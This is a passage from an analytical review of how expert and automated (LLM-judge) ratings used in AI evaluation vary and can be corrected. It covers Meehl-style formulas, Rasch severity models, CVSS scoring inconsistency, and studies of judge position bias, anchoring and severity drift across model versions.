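Another reason agreement within these panels is a poor measure of certainty is that it does not show how much the answer depends on the model. On the ransomware questions, first estimates differed by 2.4 points between different invented experts played by the same model, and by 4.8 points when different models played the same expert. After the panelists had seen the summary, these gaps were 0.5 and 4.4 points, so changing the model moved the answer almost nine times as far as changing the expert. Adding more invented experts would not remove errors that come from the model playing them.

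The panelists' individual ranges were also unreliable. They contained the true benchmark score only 39 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz recommend treating the spread of first estimates and the differences between models as better signs of uncertainty than the panel's final spread.

Human experts could take the same test and predict hidden benchmark scores. If half discussed their predictions before revising them and the other half revised alone, the organisers could measure whether the discussion step of the IDEA procedure makes experts more accurate. They would also learn how often each expert's ranges contain the true score before relying on that expert's ranges for attacks nobody has yet observed.

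## Correcting expert ratings with formulas

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of predicting how people would turn out, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. An expert could study a person's file and form an opinion, or a clerk could put facts from the file into a formula. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in nearly every comparison he found. This suggests another way to deal with inconsistent raters, by changing how their ratings are combined instead of trying to change the raters.

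### When a rule beats the expert

Later reviews reached the same conclusion with far more data. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) covered 136 studies, in which the formula almost always equalled or beat the expert. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* puts the share of studies that favoured the expert at no more than 5 percent.

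*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that formulas had a modest advantage in studies of health and behaviour, where they were on average about 10 percent more accurate than experts. Formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis. The two reviews cover largely the same studies, so they do not independently confirm each other.

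Lewis Goldberg and Robyn Dawes found that formulas built from experts' past judgments, without using the true outcomes, were often more accurate than the experts themselves. The method is to record the facts an expert had about each case, find the weights that best reproduce the expert's verdicts, and apply those weights to new cases.

Such a formula can win because it never has an off day. Suppose the best possible weighting of the facts correlates at 0.7 with the outcome, and a formula using the expert's weights correlates at 0.9 with that best one. The expert's actual verdicts correlate at only 0.7 with their own formula, because the expert applies the weights unevenly. If these departures are pure noise, the correlations with the outcome are

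formula: 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63

expert: 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.44.

Some departures from the formula are informative, since an expert may notice something it leaves out. In this example, the expert would match the formula's accuracy only if the departures correlated at about 0.37 with the part of the outcome that the listed facts can't predict. In real studies, the formula's gain over the expert is usually slight and varies a lot.

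To show when overruling a formula is useful, Meehl described a man who goes to the cinema every week but has just broken his leg. A formula based on his habits would predict another visit, but anyone who knew about the leg would overrule it. However, experts who are allowed to overrule a formula tend to do so too often and lose some of its advantage.

### Which AI evaluations suit a formula

These comparisons needed facts that could be listed in advance and an outcome that could be measured later. Code review comes fairly close to meeting both requirements. The facts could include the size of a patch and the number of files it touches, and the outcome could be whether the maintainers revert it within a year. Predictions of benchmark scores also qualify, because the actual score eventually becomes known.

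Most ratings of chatbot answers have no known outcome to check them against. Nobody tracks what happens to the patient who read the advice about chest pain, and no outcome exists yet for estimates of the probability of human extinction. A developer could still fit a formula to a physician's past ratings, but would have no direct way to find out whether the formula was more accurate than the physician.

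The developer could run a partial test. The physician would note specific facts about 200 answers, such as whether each one gives the right dose, and also give each answer an overall score. The developer would use 100 of the answers to fit a formula that predicts the score from those facts, then apply it to the other 100. If the formula's scores matched a separate panel's average scores better than the physician's own scores did, the formula would have removed some of the physician's noise. It would not have removed any bias that the physician shares with the panel.

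### Averaging

The simplest formula is an average. As the first section explained, its expected squared error is the squared bias plus the noise variance divided by the number of raters. With a bias of 0.3 points and noise with a standard deviation of 0.8, the results are:

| Independent raters | Squared bias | Remaining noise | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
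| 2 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

Going from one rater to four removes almost two thirds of the error. With sixteen raters, most of the remaining error is bias, so money would be better spent on finding the cause of the bias than on hiring more raters.

The table assumes independent errors. If raters talk first, or see the same suggestion, their errors will be correlated. With a correlation of c between any two raters' errors, the noise in an average of k raters is

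noise variance × (c + (1 − c) ÷ k).

If c is 0.2, sixteen raters have an expected squared error of 0.25, the same as four independent ones.

Asking one expert repeatedly is also a poor substitute for asking several. If half the noise variance comes from lasting differences between experts and half from the occasion, even unlimited repeat ratings by one expert would remove only the second half. The remaining error would be 0.41, the same as with two experts who each rate the answer once.

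Researchers often want to know how reliable a panel's average will be. The Spearman-Brown formula gives this from r, the reliability of a single rater:

reliability of k raters = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r).

The counselling experts in the earlier study had single-rater ICCs of around 0.23 on most scales. Averaging the ratings of ten such experts would give a reliability of 2.3 ÷ 3.07, or about 0.75. Reaching 0.90 would take about 30 experts, and they could still share a bias.

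On a fixed budget, several experts should read the same answer if a developer must decide whether that answer is safe, but to estimate a system's average quality, it is usually better to have more answers rated once each. Suppose the true quality of answers has a variance of 1, the noise variance is still 0.64, and a developer can pay for 400 ratings. Rating 400 answers once gives a standard error of 0.064 points, while rating 100 answers four times gives 0.108. Some answers still need several raters, because without overlap nobody can tell a harsh rater from one who received bad answers.

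### Rater severity, term by term

Educational testers have long had this problem with essay markers, and many of them use the many-facet Rasch model to deal with it. The model concerns the choice between two neighbouring scores, such as 3 and 4. It describes the natural logarithm of the odds of giving the higher one:

log-odds of k over k − 1 = quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity − threshold for k.

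Quality describes the answer, and severity describes how strictly the rater scores. Criterion difficulty is included because high marks may be harder to earn on some criteria than on others, for example on completeness than on grammar. The threshold reflects how hard it is to move from one score to the next, so the step from 3 to 4 can be harder or easier than the step from 4 to 5.

For example, an answer might have a quality of 1.5, with a criterion difficulty of 0.5 and a threshold of 0. For a rater with a severity of 1, the log-odds are 0, so scores of 3 and 4 are equally likely. For a lenient rater with a severity of −1, the log-odds are 2, so a 4 is about seven times as likely as a 3.

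Some versions give each rater their own thresholds, so they can describe a rater who avoids the ends of the scale. Suppose quality minus difficulty minus severity equals 1 on a four-point scale. A rater with thresholds of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 would give the top score 53 percent of the time. A rater with thresholds of −3, 0 and 3 would give it only 9 percent of the time and would mostly give a 3. Both raters have the same average threshold, so a single severity figure would not show this difference.

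### When correcting for severity changes the winner

Two systems can swap places if different people rated them. In this example, a strict panel rated system X and a lenient panel rated system Y. Both panels also rated a shared set of answers. (Ordinary scores are enough to show the logic.)

| | Strict panel | Lenient panel |
|---|---|---|
| Average for the shared answers | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Average for system X | 5.0 | not rated |
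| Average for system Y | not rated | 5.5 |

On raw scores, Y wins by half a point. But on the answers both panels rated, the strict panel scores one point below the midpoint between the panels and the lenient panel one point above it. Correcting for this raises X to 6.0 and lowers Y to 4.5, so X wins by 1.5 points. If the panels had not rated any of the same answers, it would have been impossible to tell whether the panels or the systems differed.

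Now let both panels rate both systems, with the same standards as before:

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Strict panel | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Lenient panel | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Average | 6.0 | 4.5 |

X is 1.5 points ahead on each panel and on average. Severity raises or lowers both systems' scores equally, so it cancels out of the comparison and no correction is needed. Having every rater score some answers from every system is therefore a better safeguard than any later adjustment.

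The correction also adds some error of its own, because the severity estimates are noisy. Suppose two raters, each with the noise of 0.8 points used above, have scored only ten answers in common. The estimated difference in their severity has a standard error of about 0.36 points. Correcting is clearly worthwhile if the true difference is 2 points. But if it is 0.3, correcting adds a squared error of about 0.13, compared with 0.09 from ignoring the difference.

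### A test on machine-written summaries

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the model to ratings of news summaries that OpenAI had released. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries from 19 sources for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. Most of the sources were language models, and one was human writers. The raters' training for this task doesn't make them experts in the sense used here.

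Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also tended to give scores near the middle of the scale. On raw averages, the T5 model ranked first among the language models, followed by a model trained on news summaries and then one trained with human feedback. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above every other source, including the human writers.

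Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems looked good only because lenient raters scored them. This is doubtful because most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, so a harsh rater would have lowered every system's scores together, as in the second table above.

The analysis may have caused part of the change. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model to each system because a single model did not work with these data. Separate fits don't automatically share a zero point, so a quality of 1 may mean different things for different systems. Separate fits also allow a rater's severity to differ between systems. If a rater disliked one system's summaries, the model could count this as severity and raise its estimate of the system's quality to compensate.

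Some of the reordering also had nothing to do with raters, since a simpler statistical model with no rater terms had already moved one of the human-feedback models from third place to second. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe their results as a proof of concept, which seems right. A useful check would be to compare systems only within each rater's scores, where the rater's severity cancels out without any statistical model.

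### What severity correction leaves behind

Even a successful correction removes only part of the disagreement. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted the Rasch model to ratings of 1,600 summaries by three experts and five crowdworkers. After the model accounted for summary quality, rater severity and criterion, individual ratings still differed from its predictions by a root mean squared error of about 0.9 points on a five-point scale. Similarly, Cortes and Lawrence attributed only about 9 percent of the variance in NeurIPS scores to differences in how harshly reviewers score.

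The standard model also assumes that all raters are equally consistent and that each rater's severity is constant, which may not be true. In *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) extend the model to let consistency differ between raters and change over a session. Their version also lets a rater be harsher on one particular subject and lets the previous subject influence the next score, which is another way to correct for order. They tested it on simulated data, smell ratings and assessments of health professionals, but not on ratings of AI.

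Giving more weight to consistent raters can help considerably. Suppose one rater has a noise variance of 0.25 and another has a variance of 1. A plain average of their scores has a variance of 0.31. Giving the more consistent rater 80 percent of the weight lowers it to 0.20. But a consistent rater may be consistently wrong, in which case the extra weight adds bias. More flexible models also have more parameters, and AI evaluations with three or four experts may not have enough ratings to estimate them.

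The model can also be used to find faults in the questions. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, argue that when ratings don't fit the Rasch model, researchers should treat this as information about the raters or the questions, and not switch to a model that fits better. Their example is a large survey of hate speech that originally offered five answers about whether a comment called for genocide. The thresholds between these answers did not work as intended, so the survey's creators reduced the five answers to two. A rubric for AI answers could have the same fault if it offers seven grades of "helpful" and experts can tell only three apart.

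### Corrections for pairs

Similar formulas exist for ratings in which people choose the better of two answers. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, start from the standard model, in which the log-odds that A beats B equal the difference in their quality. They then add terms for position, length and a judge's liking for certain systems:

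log-odds that A wins = quality of A − quality of B + position effect + length effect + (liking for A − liking for B).

Katoch and colleagues fitted this to an automated judge's verdicts, but the same terms could describe people's. Their estimate for length was 0.163, which means that an answer one standard deviation longer has a 54 percent chance of winning instead of 50 percent.

The estimate for position was −0.165, with a reported 95 percent interval of −0.253 to +0.076. That interval includes zero, although the paper treats the bias as confirmed. The plus sign is probably a misprint, because the estimate lies halfway between −0.253 and −0.076.

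These terms work only if the data can separate their effects from the quality of the answers. Showing the answers in random order does this for position. If physicians from one hospital are the only judges of an answer by their own colleagues, a high rating could reflect either loyalty or quality, so the panel also needs outside judges.

### Rubrics as scoring rules

A rubric can also split one large judgment into smaller ones and combine them by a fixed rule. In the study by Bologna and colleagues, physicians rated answers to patients' questions either as a whole or by judging up to six sentences separately. When they judged sentences separately, the whole answer counted as incorrect if any of those sentences was incorrect, and as relevant if at least one was relevant.

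| Question | Kappa, whole answer | Kappa, single sentences | Kappa, sentences combined by rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Is it relevant? | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Does it communicate risks? | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Splitting the answer into single sentences improved agreement about correctness but sharply reduced agreement about relevance. Bologna and colleagues suggest that a physician can check one sentence against medical knowledge, but needs the whole answer to judge whether it addresses the question. In a survey, the physicians also said that single sentences were harder to rate when context mattered.

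The gain in agreement on correctness may be smaller than it looks. Bologna and colleagues used a version of kappa that assumes raters would choose every label equally often by chance. With two labels, a kappa of 0.88 means the physicians agreed on 94 percent of answers. Two physicians who each rejected 3 percent of answers, but never the same ones, would also agree on 94 percent, so the figure doesn't show that splitting the answer helped physicians find the same errors.

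The rule can also add mistakes. If a physician wrongly rejects 3 percent of correct sentences, independently each time, an answer with six correct sentences will fail about 17 percent of the time. Requiring two physicians to reject the same sentence would reduce these wrong rejections but miss more real errors.

Rating sentences took nearly twice as long as rating whole answers, so Bologna and colleagues tested rating fewer sentences. Scores based on three sentences correlated above 0.8 with scores based on six, but the three were among the six, which inflates the correlation. It would be about 0.71 even if the ratings of different sentences in an answer were completely unrelated. The shortcut is risky for judging safety because, if one of the six sentences contains a dangerous dose, a random choice of three will miss it half the time.

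### Rankings by authors and reviewers

Conferences could also correct scores using someone's ranking of several papers. At ICML 2023, organisers asked authors who had submitted more than one paper to rank their own submissions. *From Authors to Reviewers* (Wang and Shi, 2025) discusses this experiment and proposes an alternative.

The correction changes the review scores as little as possible until they fit the ranking. Suppose an author ranks papers A, B and C from best to worst, and reviewers give them average scores of 5, 6 and 4. A and B are in the wrong order, so the method gives both their average of 5.5, and C keeps its 4. (Statisticians call this isotonic regression, and it minimises the sum of the squared changes.)

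According to Wang and Shi, the corrected ICML scores had much smaller errors than the raw ones, but the conference had promised authors that their rankings would not affect decisions. Authors might rank less honestly if acceptance were at stake. Honesty is provably an author's best strategy under certain conditions, but Wang and Shi note that the proof assumes a single conference, while real authors come back every year and can experiment.

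Using author rankings to correct scores could also be unfair, because it would make scores less noisy for prolific authors but not for newcomers with one paper. Only 4,505 of the 18,535 authors at ICML 2023, or about 24 percent, had two or more submissions. The rankings also contain errors, as co-authors at NeurIPS disagreed about a third of the time on which of their papers was better.

Wang and Shi therefore suggest using each reviewer's ranking of the papers they read. Severity doesn't affect this ranking, because a reviewer who takes two points off every paper still puts them in the same order. The method first puts all papers that never lose a comparison in the top tier, removes them, and repeats this with the rest. Average scores decide the order within each tier. The method then adjusts the scores to fit this order and averages the adjusted scores with the originals.

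Wang and Shi tested this on 6,538 simulated papers whose true quality they knew. The table gives each method's typical error (root mean squared).

| Simulated reviewers | Plain average | Reviewers' rankings | Authors' rankings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate differences in severity | 0.850 | 0.752 | 0.787 | 0.709 |
| Large differences in severity | 1.077 | 0.888 | 0.984 | 0.829 |
| No differences in severity | 0.589 | 0.614 | 0.555 | 0.585 |

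Reviewers' rankings helped when severity varied and did slight harm when it didn't. The simulation's assumptions favored both authors' and reviewers' rankings. It assumed that authors knew the true order of their papers, and it drew each reviewer's ranking from the papers' true quality, separately from the mistakes in that reviewer's initial scores. A real reviewer who misunderstands a proof will probably carry the mistake into both the score and the ranking.

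The comparison also leaves out the obvious alternative of estimating each reviewer's severity and subtracting it. Wang and Shi present the method as an illustration, and it would need a trial with real reviewers. Experts who rate chatbot answers could easily supply rankings for such a trial, since they often read several answers to the same question.

### A formula fed with judgments

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which companies use to decide which software flaws to repair first, shows the limits of correcting ratings with a formula. An analyst answers eight questions about a flaw, such as whether an attack needs the victim to do something. A formula then turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, so the same answers always give the same score.

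Experts can disagree on the answers that a formula takes as input. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 people who use CVSS, with an average of 6.5 years of experience. One of the flaws they assessed was stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants malicious code on a website that runs whenever someone visits the page. Only 58 percent said that this attack needs an action by the victim, although the official guidance counts visiting the page as an action.

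Users also had to judge whether the damage extends beyond the security scope of the flawed component. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." For each of the five flaws examined on this point, about 60 percent of users said no and 40 percent said yes.

Small differences in the answers can change a flaw's priority. The table shows the formula's scores for a typical flaw of this kind, with the other six answers held constant.

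| | Damage stays in scope | Damage goes beyond scope |
|---|---|---|
| Victim must act | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| No action needed | 6.5 | 7.2 |

CVSS labels scores from 4.0 to 6.9 as "medium" and scores from 7.0 to 8.9 as "high". Two analysts who agree on everything except whether visiting a page counts as an action could therefore give the same flaw different labels.

Nine months later, 59 of the users rated two of their original flaws again, mixed with two new ones. Wunder and colleagues report that 68 percent of these users changed at least one severity label. Each user had two chances to change a label, so the share of ratings that changed was lower, at 43 percent (51 of 118). Of those 51 ratings, 27 moved to a higher severity and 24 to a lower one, so most of the change looks like noise rather than a general shift towards strictness.

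The rate may be lower for ordinary flaws, because Wunder and colleagues deliberately repeated some that had caused disagreement. Still, this is a rare repeat test of working professionals, and their task resembles judging the security of an AI system. Consulting the official documents during assessments predicted how many questions they answered correctly, but years of using CVSS did not. People who consult the documents may be more careful in other ways, but about 30 percent of users had never read them, so there is room for improvement.

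A formula also doesn't stop people from judging the case as a whole. One user admitted choosing an answer arbitrarily to lower the score to the level that seemed right. Similarly, an expert with a detailed rubric for chatbot answers could decide that an answer deserves a 4 and then score each part to match. Hiding the total until the expert has submitted every part would make this harder.

Many of the inputs to the formulas in Meehl's tradition were test scores or matters of record, which gave those formulas an advantage over CVSS. A rubric for AI answers can get closer to such inputs by asking about checkable facts. When the inputs have to be opinions, several experts can answer each question separately, and the formula can use their average or majority answer.

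### When the disagreement is about standards

All these methods treat differences between raters as error. That is a mistake when experts disagree about what makes a good answer, as the psychiatrists did about disclaimers. A severity correction would treat the psychiatrist who wanted disclaimers as a harsh rater and raise all their scores. The scores would look more consistent, but they would hide the disagreement about whether chatbots should include disclaimers.

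An alternative is to look for groups of raters who share a standard. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* describes a model that groups annotators by how they label texts as racist or not. It then scores how racist each text is by each group's standard, without forcing the scores into one consensus.

For a medical chatbot, this could mean reporting that one group of physicians accepts 90 percent of answers about chest pain and another accepts 60 percent, because the second group wants every answer to recommend an ambulance. The developer could learn what to change from the two separate figures, but not from an overall figure of 75 percent.

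Finding such groups requires many raters who have judged the same answers. In a panel of three, each rater could be a group of one, so the model could not distinguish a shared school of thought from one rater's personal habit.

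## Replacing expert ratings with automated scoring

The formulas in the previous section still need people to supply the ratings, but automated scoring takes people out of most of the work. It can use a fixed test, which applies a written rule, or an automated judge, a language model that scores or compares answers. Fixed tests score the same answer the same way every time but may measure the wrong thing. Automated judges can assess qualities that no rule captures, but they have many of the faults of human raters.

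### What fixed tests leave out

A fixed test might check whether a patch makes a program run correctly, or whether a medical answer contains the right dose. It gives the same result every time it scores a given answer, so the noise term in the error formula from the first section is zero and all of its error is bias. The tests in SWE-bench Verified accepted patches that METR's maintainers rejected, and rerunning the tests would not have changed those results.

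Park, Chang and Park (2026), in *CodeHOI*, scored the same results with fixed tests and an automated judge. They asked four language models to write programs that simulate hands moving objects, such as lifting the lid off a pot. The fixed tests checked whether the lid ended up off the pot, whether a hand passed through solid matter, and whether anything floated. By these tests, the models solved 62.5 percent of the tasks on average. The figure fell to 49.4 percent when results also had to score at least 3 out of 5 from the automated judge on each of four visual qualities, such as how natural the hands looked.

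About a fifth of the results that passed the fixed tests therefore got a low visual score. The tests could still be right, because a simulation can obey the laws of physics and look odd, but the gap shows how much the success rate depends on what the designers chose to measure. Their choice of limits mattered less. Reducing the depth that hands could sink into an object from 5 millimetres to 3 lowered the average success rate by only 2.2 points.

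The two methods can also work together. While the programs were still being revised, Park and colleagues let warnings from the fixed tests cap the judge's scores, so that the judge could not approve something that contradicted the measurements. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the company Forum AI, recommends using ordinary code for every step that needs no judgment, such as adding up scores or applying deductions, which leaves fewer steps where a language model can make a mistake.

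### When an automated judge rates the same item again

A language model normally picks each word at random from a set of likely ones, so an automated judge can give different verdicts on the same answer. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured this with three freely available models, running each three times with the same instructions and settings. In one task, the models decided whether a summary was consistent with the original article, and in another they chose the better of two conversations or called a tie.

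The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for the three runs, where 1 means perfect agreement. It also shows how accurately the models classified the summaries, compared with human labels.

| Judge | Alpha, summaries | Alpha, conversations | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three runs | Accuracy, randomness off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
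| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Even Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3 percent of the conversations. If the rest all split two to one, two runs would agree about 74 percent of the time on average.

Developers can make a judge almost perfectly repeatable by turning its randomness off. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that this hurts accuracy, but the loss was only 0.2 to 0.7 points compared with an average single run with randomness on, which is within or close to the normal variation between runs. The clearer result is that a majority vote over three runs was 1.2 to 2.5 points more accurate than a single run. Voting doesn't help with the randomness off, because every run repeats the same mistakes.

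These are fairly old models, and newer ones can be much more consistent. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on handwritten exams from a computer graphics course in Saudi Arabia. The system graded 60 papers in about 45 minutes. It regraded 15 papers in a separate session a week later, and the two sets of total scores had an ICC of 0.96.

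On a different set of 20 papers, the system's grades averaged 0.68 marks out of 20 higher than those of AlGhamdi, who taught the course and was the only human grader. The average absolute difference was 0.85 marks, so about 90 percent of the total difference came from papers the system scored higher. Because the two samples did not overlap, the study does not directly show that the system graded higher than AlGhamdi in both sessions. But the ICC was 0.96, so grading the 20 papers again would probably have produced a similar gap.

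The comparison also cannot show who was right, since the lecturer may have been strict. The high ICC does not resolve this. Self-consistency is even weaker evidence of accuracy for automated judges than for people, because a developer can obtain it by changing one setting.

### Swapping the two answers

Park and colleagues also tested position bias in four recent models. Each judged 120 pairs of simulations in both orders.

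| Judge | Verdicts that changed when the order was reversed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.7% |

With 120 pairs, the 95 percent interval is roughly 14 to 28 percent for Opus 5.5 and 7 to 19 percent for Astra, so the ranking of the four judges is uncertain.

As with the crowdworkers who saw pairs in both orders, some of these changes may be noise. A judge that ignored position but departed from its usual verdict 11 percent of the time would change about 20 percent of its verdicts between runs, equal to the highest figure in the table. Running the judge again in the original order would show how much of the change comes from noise.

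The rate was higher in *FiRE* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of translation with older models. Seven language models judged which of two Chinese translations of an English sentence was more faithful, more fluent or closer in style, and more than 30 percent of their verdicts changed when the translations swapped places. The changes were not concentrated in the pairs on which human annotators disagreed, so hard cases alone do not explain them.

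Gao and colleagues then combined each model's three verdicts into one overall choice. For DeepSeek-R1, about 23 percent of these choices still changed with the order, but its agreement with human annotators changed only from 65.3 to 65.9 percent. About as many wrong choices must have become right as right ones became wrong, so a developer who checked only the agreement rate would not have noticed a problem.

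Order effects may not cancel out. Gao and colleagues also tested MT-Ranker, a model trained specifically to rank translations. When they reversed the order, agreement with human annotators fell from 60.9 to 44.6 percent for one version and from 61.6 to 41.9 percent for another.

These results aren't directly comparable with those of the native speakers in India, who kept more than 90 percent of their verdicts. Those were majority votes of three people on chatbot answers, while these are single verdicts on simulations and translations. Researchers would have to give people and automated judges the same pairs, with the same option to call a tie, to learn which are more sensitive to order.

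### Earlier items in the same conversation

Developers sometimes save money by sending many items to a judge in one long conversation, so the judge's input includes its earlier verdicts. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether those verdicts affect the next one. Twelve language models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready to use, whether a forum comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each model judged items both alone and after 5 to 50 others. The earlier answers in a conversation were 90 percent "yes", 90 percent "no" or balanced between the two.

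The earlier answers changed the chance of a "no" by about five percentage points on average. Five earlier items had as much effect as fifty. Conversations full of "no" had about one and a half times the effect of conversations full of "yes", and even a balanced mix of earlier answers made "no" more likely.

Temkit concludes that the models drift towards their earlier verdicts, which would be the opposite of the alternation among asylum judges and loan officers. The direction is less certain than the paper suggests, because it defines a positive score as a shift towards the earlier verdicts but reports a negative average. Either the definition or the sign is probably a mistake, and recounting the raw verdicts would show which. About 7 percent of responses also contained no clear yes or no. Under the least favourable assumption about them, the standardised effect would shrink from 0.17 to about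 0.03.

The effect seemed largest on difficult items, but Temkit cautions against relying on the difficulty labels. Temkit had labeled each of the 63 items clear or ambiguous. Five outside annotators then relabeled them and agreed only moderately, with an alpha of 0.53 overall and 0.28 for code. The "ambiguous" label predicted a larger effect only because the models also wavered on some of those items when they saw them alone.

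The standardised effect was larger on items where a model's answers varied over ten runs (0.36) than on items where they never did (0.15). Part of this difference may arise because an item that already gets "no" every time cannot get it more often. Still, the effect appears to be strongest on borderline items, where a developer most needs a fair verdict.

### The order of the questions

The order of questions about a single item can also affect a model's answers. In a study of hate speech, Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models answer ten questions about each comment, starting with its sentiment and ending with whether it called for genocide. When they reversed the order, four of the nine models became significantly less likely to choose the more hateful of two neighbouring answers.

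For those four models, the odds of the more hateful answer fell by a factor of between 1.31 and 1.84. A 50 percent chance in the original order would drop to between 35 and 43 percent. The four scored lowest of the nine on a general index of AI capability, so stronger models may be less sensitive to question order, but nine models are too few to be sure.

### Scores from an earlier round

An automated judge may also see a score from an earlier round, for example when a system revises an answer until it passes. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested the effect of this with eight models and 20 fixed texts, on a scale from 0 to 5 with a pass mark of 4. In one condition, the judge saw only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In another, it also saw a note with an attempt number and a prior score, which was a random number below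 4 and so carried no information about the text.

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when the note was present. The average score Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave fell by 0.71 points, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the average fell by 0.41 points and the pass rate by 14 percentage points. The effect on Llama 3.1 8B was too small to detect. Neither asking for step-by-step reasoning nor warning the models to disregard the note reduced the shift in scores.

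Kapetanovic and colleagues call this anchoring, but in the usual kind, a higher number leads to a higher estimate. In a closer look at selected models, adding the note changed the scores markedly, while changing the number in it made comparatively little difference. This would also fit a simpler explanation, that any sign of an earlier rejection makes a rejection more likely. The main experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because every prior score was below the pass mark. Giving a random half of the texts a prior score of 4.5 would show whether prior scores can also raise the new ones.

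The size of the effect is weak evidence of whether automated judges are easier to anchor than experts, because the experts did a different task. In the trial, peer reviewers revised their own score for one paper after a correction, rather than scoring a text shown beside someone else's verdict.

### How harshly different judges score

Automated judges differ in severity, as human raters do. Sunkavalli (2026) measured this in *LLM Judges as Raters*, a preregistered audit of more than 110,000 scores in which 12 language models each scored 2,377 student essays at least three times. One set was practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, scored from 0 to 1,000. The other was in English and came with scores from two trained human raters.

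On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe averaged 189 points below them. Yet all 12 models correlated about equally well with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Because correlation doesn't measure severity, a developer who picks a judge by its correlation with experts would not know whether its average score is far too low.

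Humans and models scored the same English essays, so their scores can be compared directly. The two trained raters' averages differed by at most 1 percent of the scale, while the models' averages spanned 15 to 33 percent of it. Eleven models will naturally have a wider range than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the models' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times as large. Training may explain much of this difference, since the human raters had learned to apply a common standard and the models had only written instructions. Rewording the English instructions also changed which models were most severe.

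Sunkavalli's figures for the Brazilian essays show that averaging scores from several judges reduces variance more than averaging repeat runs of one judge. The variance in scores for the same essay has four parts: 4,048 from the judges' overall severity, 245 from differences in severity between essay topics, 3,471 from differences over particular essays, and 1,877 from variation between runs. Averaging repeat runs reduces only the last part, while averaging different judges reduces all four.

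| Scores for each essay | Remaining variance around the judges' shared average |
|---|---|
| One judge, one run | 9,641 |
| One judge, four runs | 8,233 |
| Four judges, one run each | 2,410 |

Running four judges once each is clearly better than running one judge four times. But 11 of the 12 models gave scores below the human average, and together they averaged 88 points below it. Adding more models of the same kind would not remove that difference. The human scores came from online marking services that don't name their raters, so model error may not explain all of the difference.

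### New versions and pass marks

A company can replace a model with a new version that scores differently. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays, and in every pair the average score changed by more than chance would explain.

| Change of model | Change in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
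| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a developer scored one system with Sonnet 4.5 and a later one with Sonnet 4.6, the later system could look 133 points worse even if it were just as good. Keeping the old version avoids this only while the provider still offers it, and one provider withdrew a model in the middle of Sunkavalli's study. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five changes in scoring, but detecting the smallest took about 100 essays.

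Sunkavalli had expected that severity could change unnoticed while agreement with human scores stayed the same. This prediction failed because agreement also changed in four of the five pairs.

Another preregistered test found no significant change in a leaderboard of the *judges*, ranked by how well they agreed with the human scores, after correcting for severity. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest change in agreement was 0.029, and only changes above 0.107 would have counted as more than chance. The test could therefore have missed moderate changes. Severity could still affect leaderboards of AI *systems* if different versions of a judge score different systems. As with human panels, it cancels out only if the same version scores every system.

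Severity matters most when a score has to reach a pass mark. At a mark of 600, 56 percent of all essays passed by their human scores but failed by Nova Lite's. Sunkavalli then used 100 essays with human scores to estimate how far the model scored below the human raters on average, and added that amount to its scores. Wrong failures dropped to 10 percent of essays, but wrong passes rose from 1 to 16 percent, which left 26 percent of essays on the wrong side of the mark.

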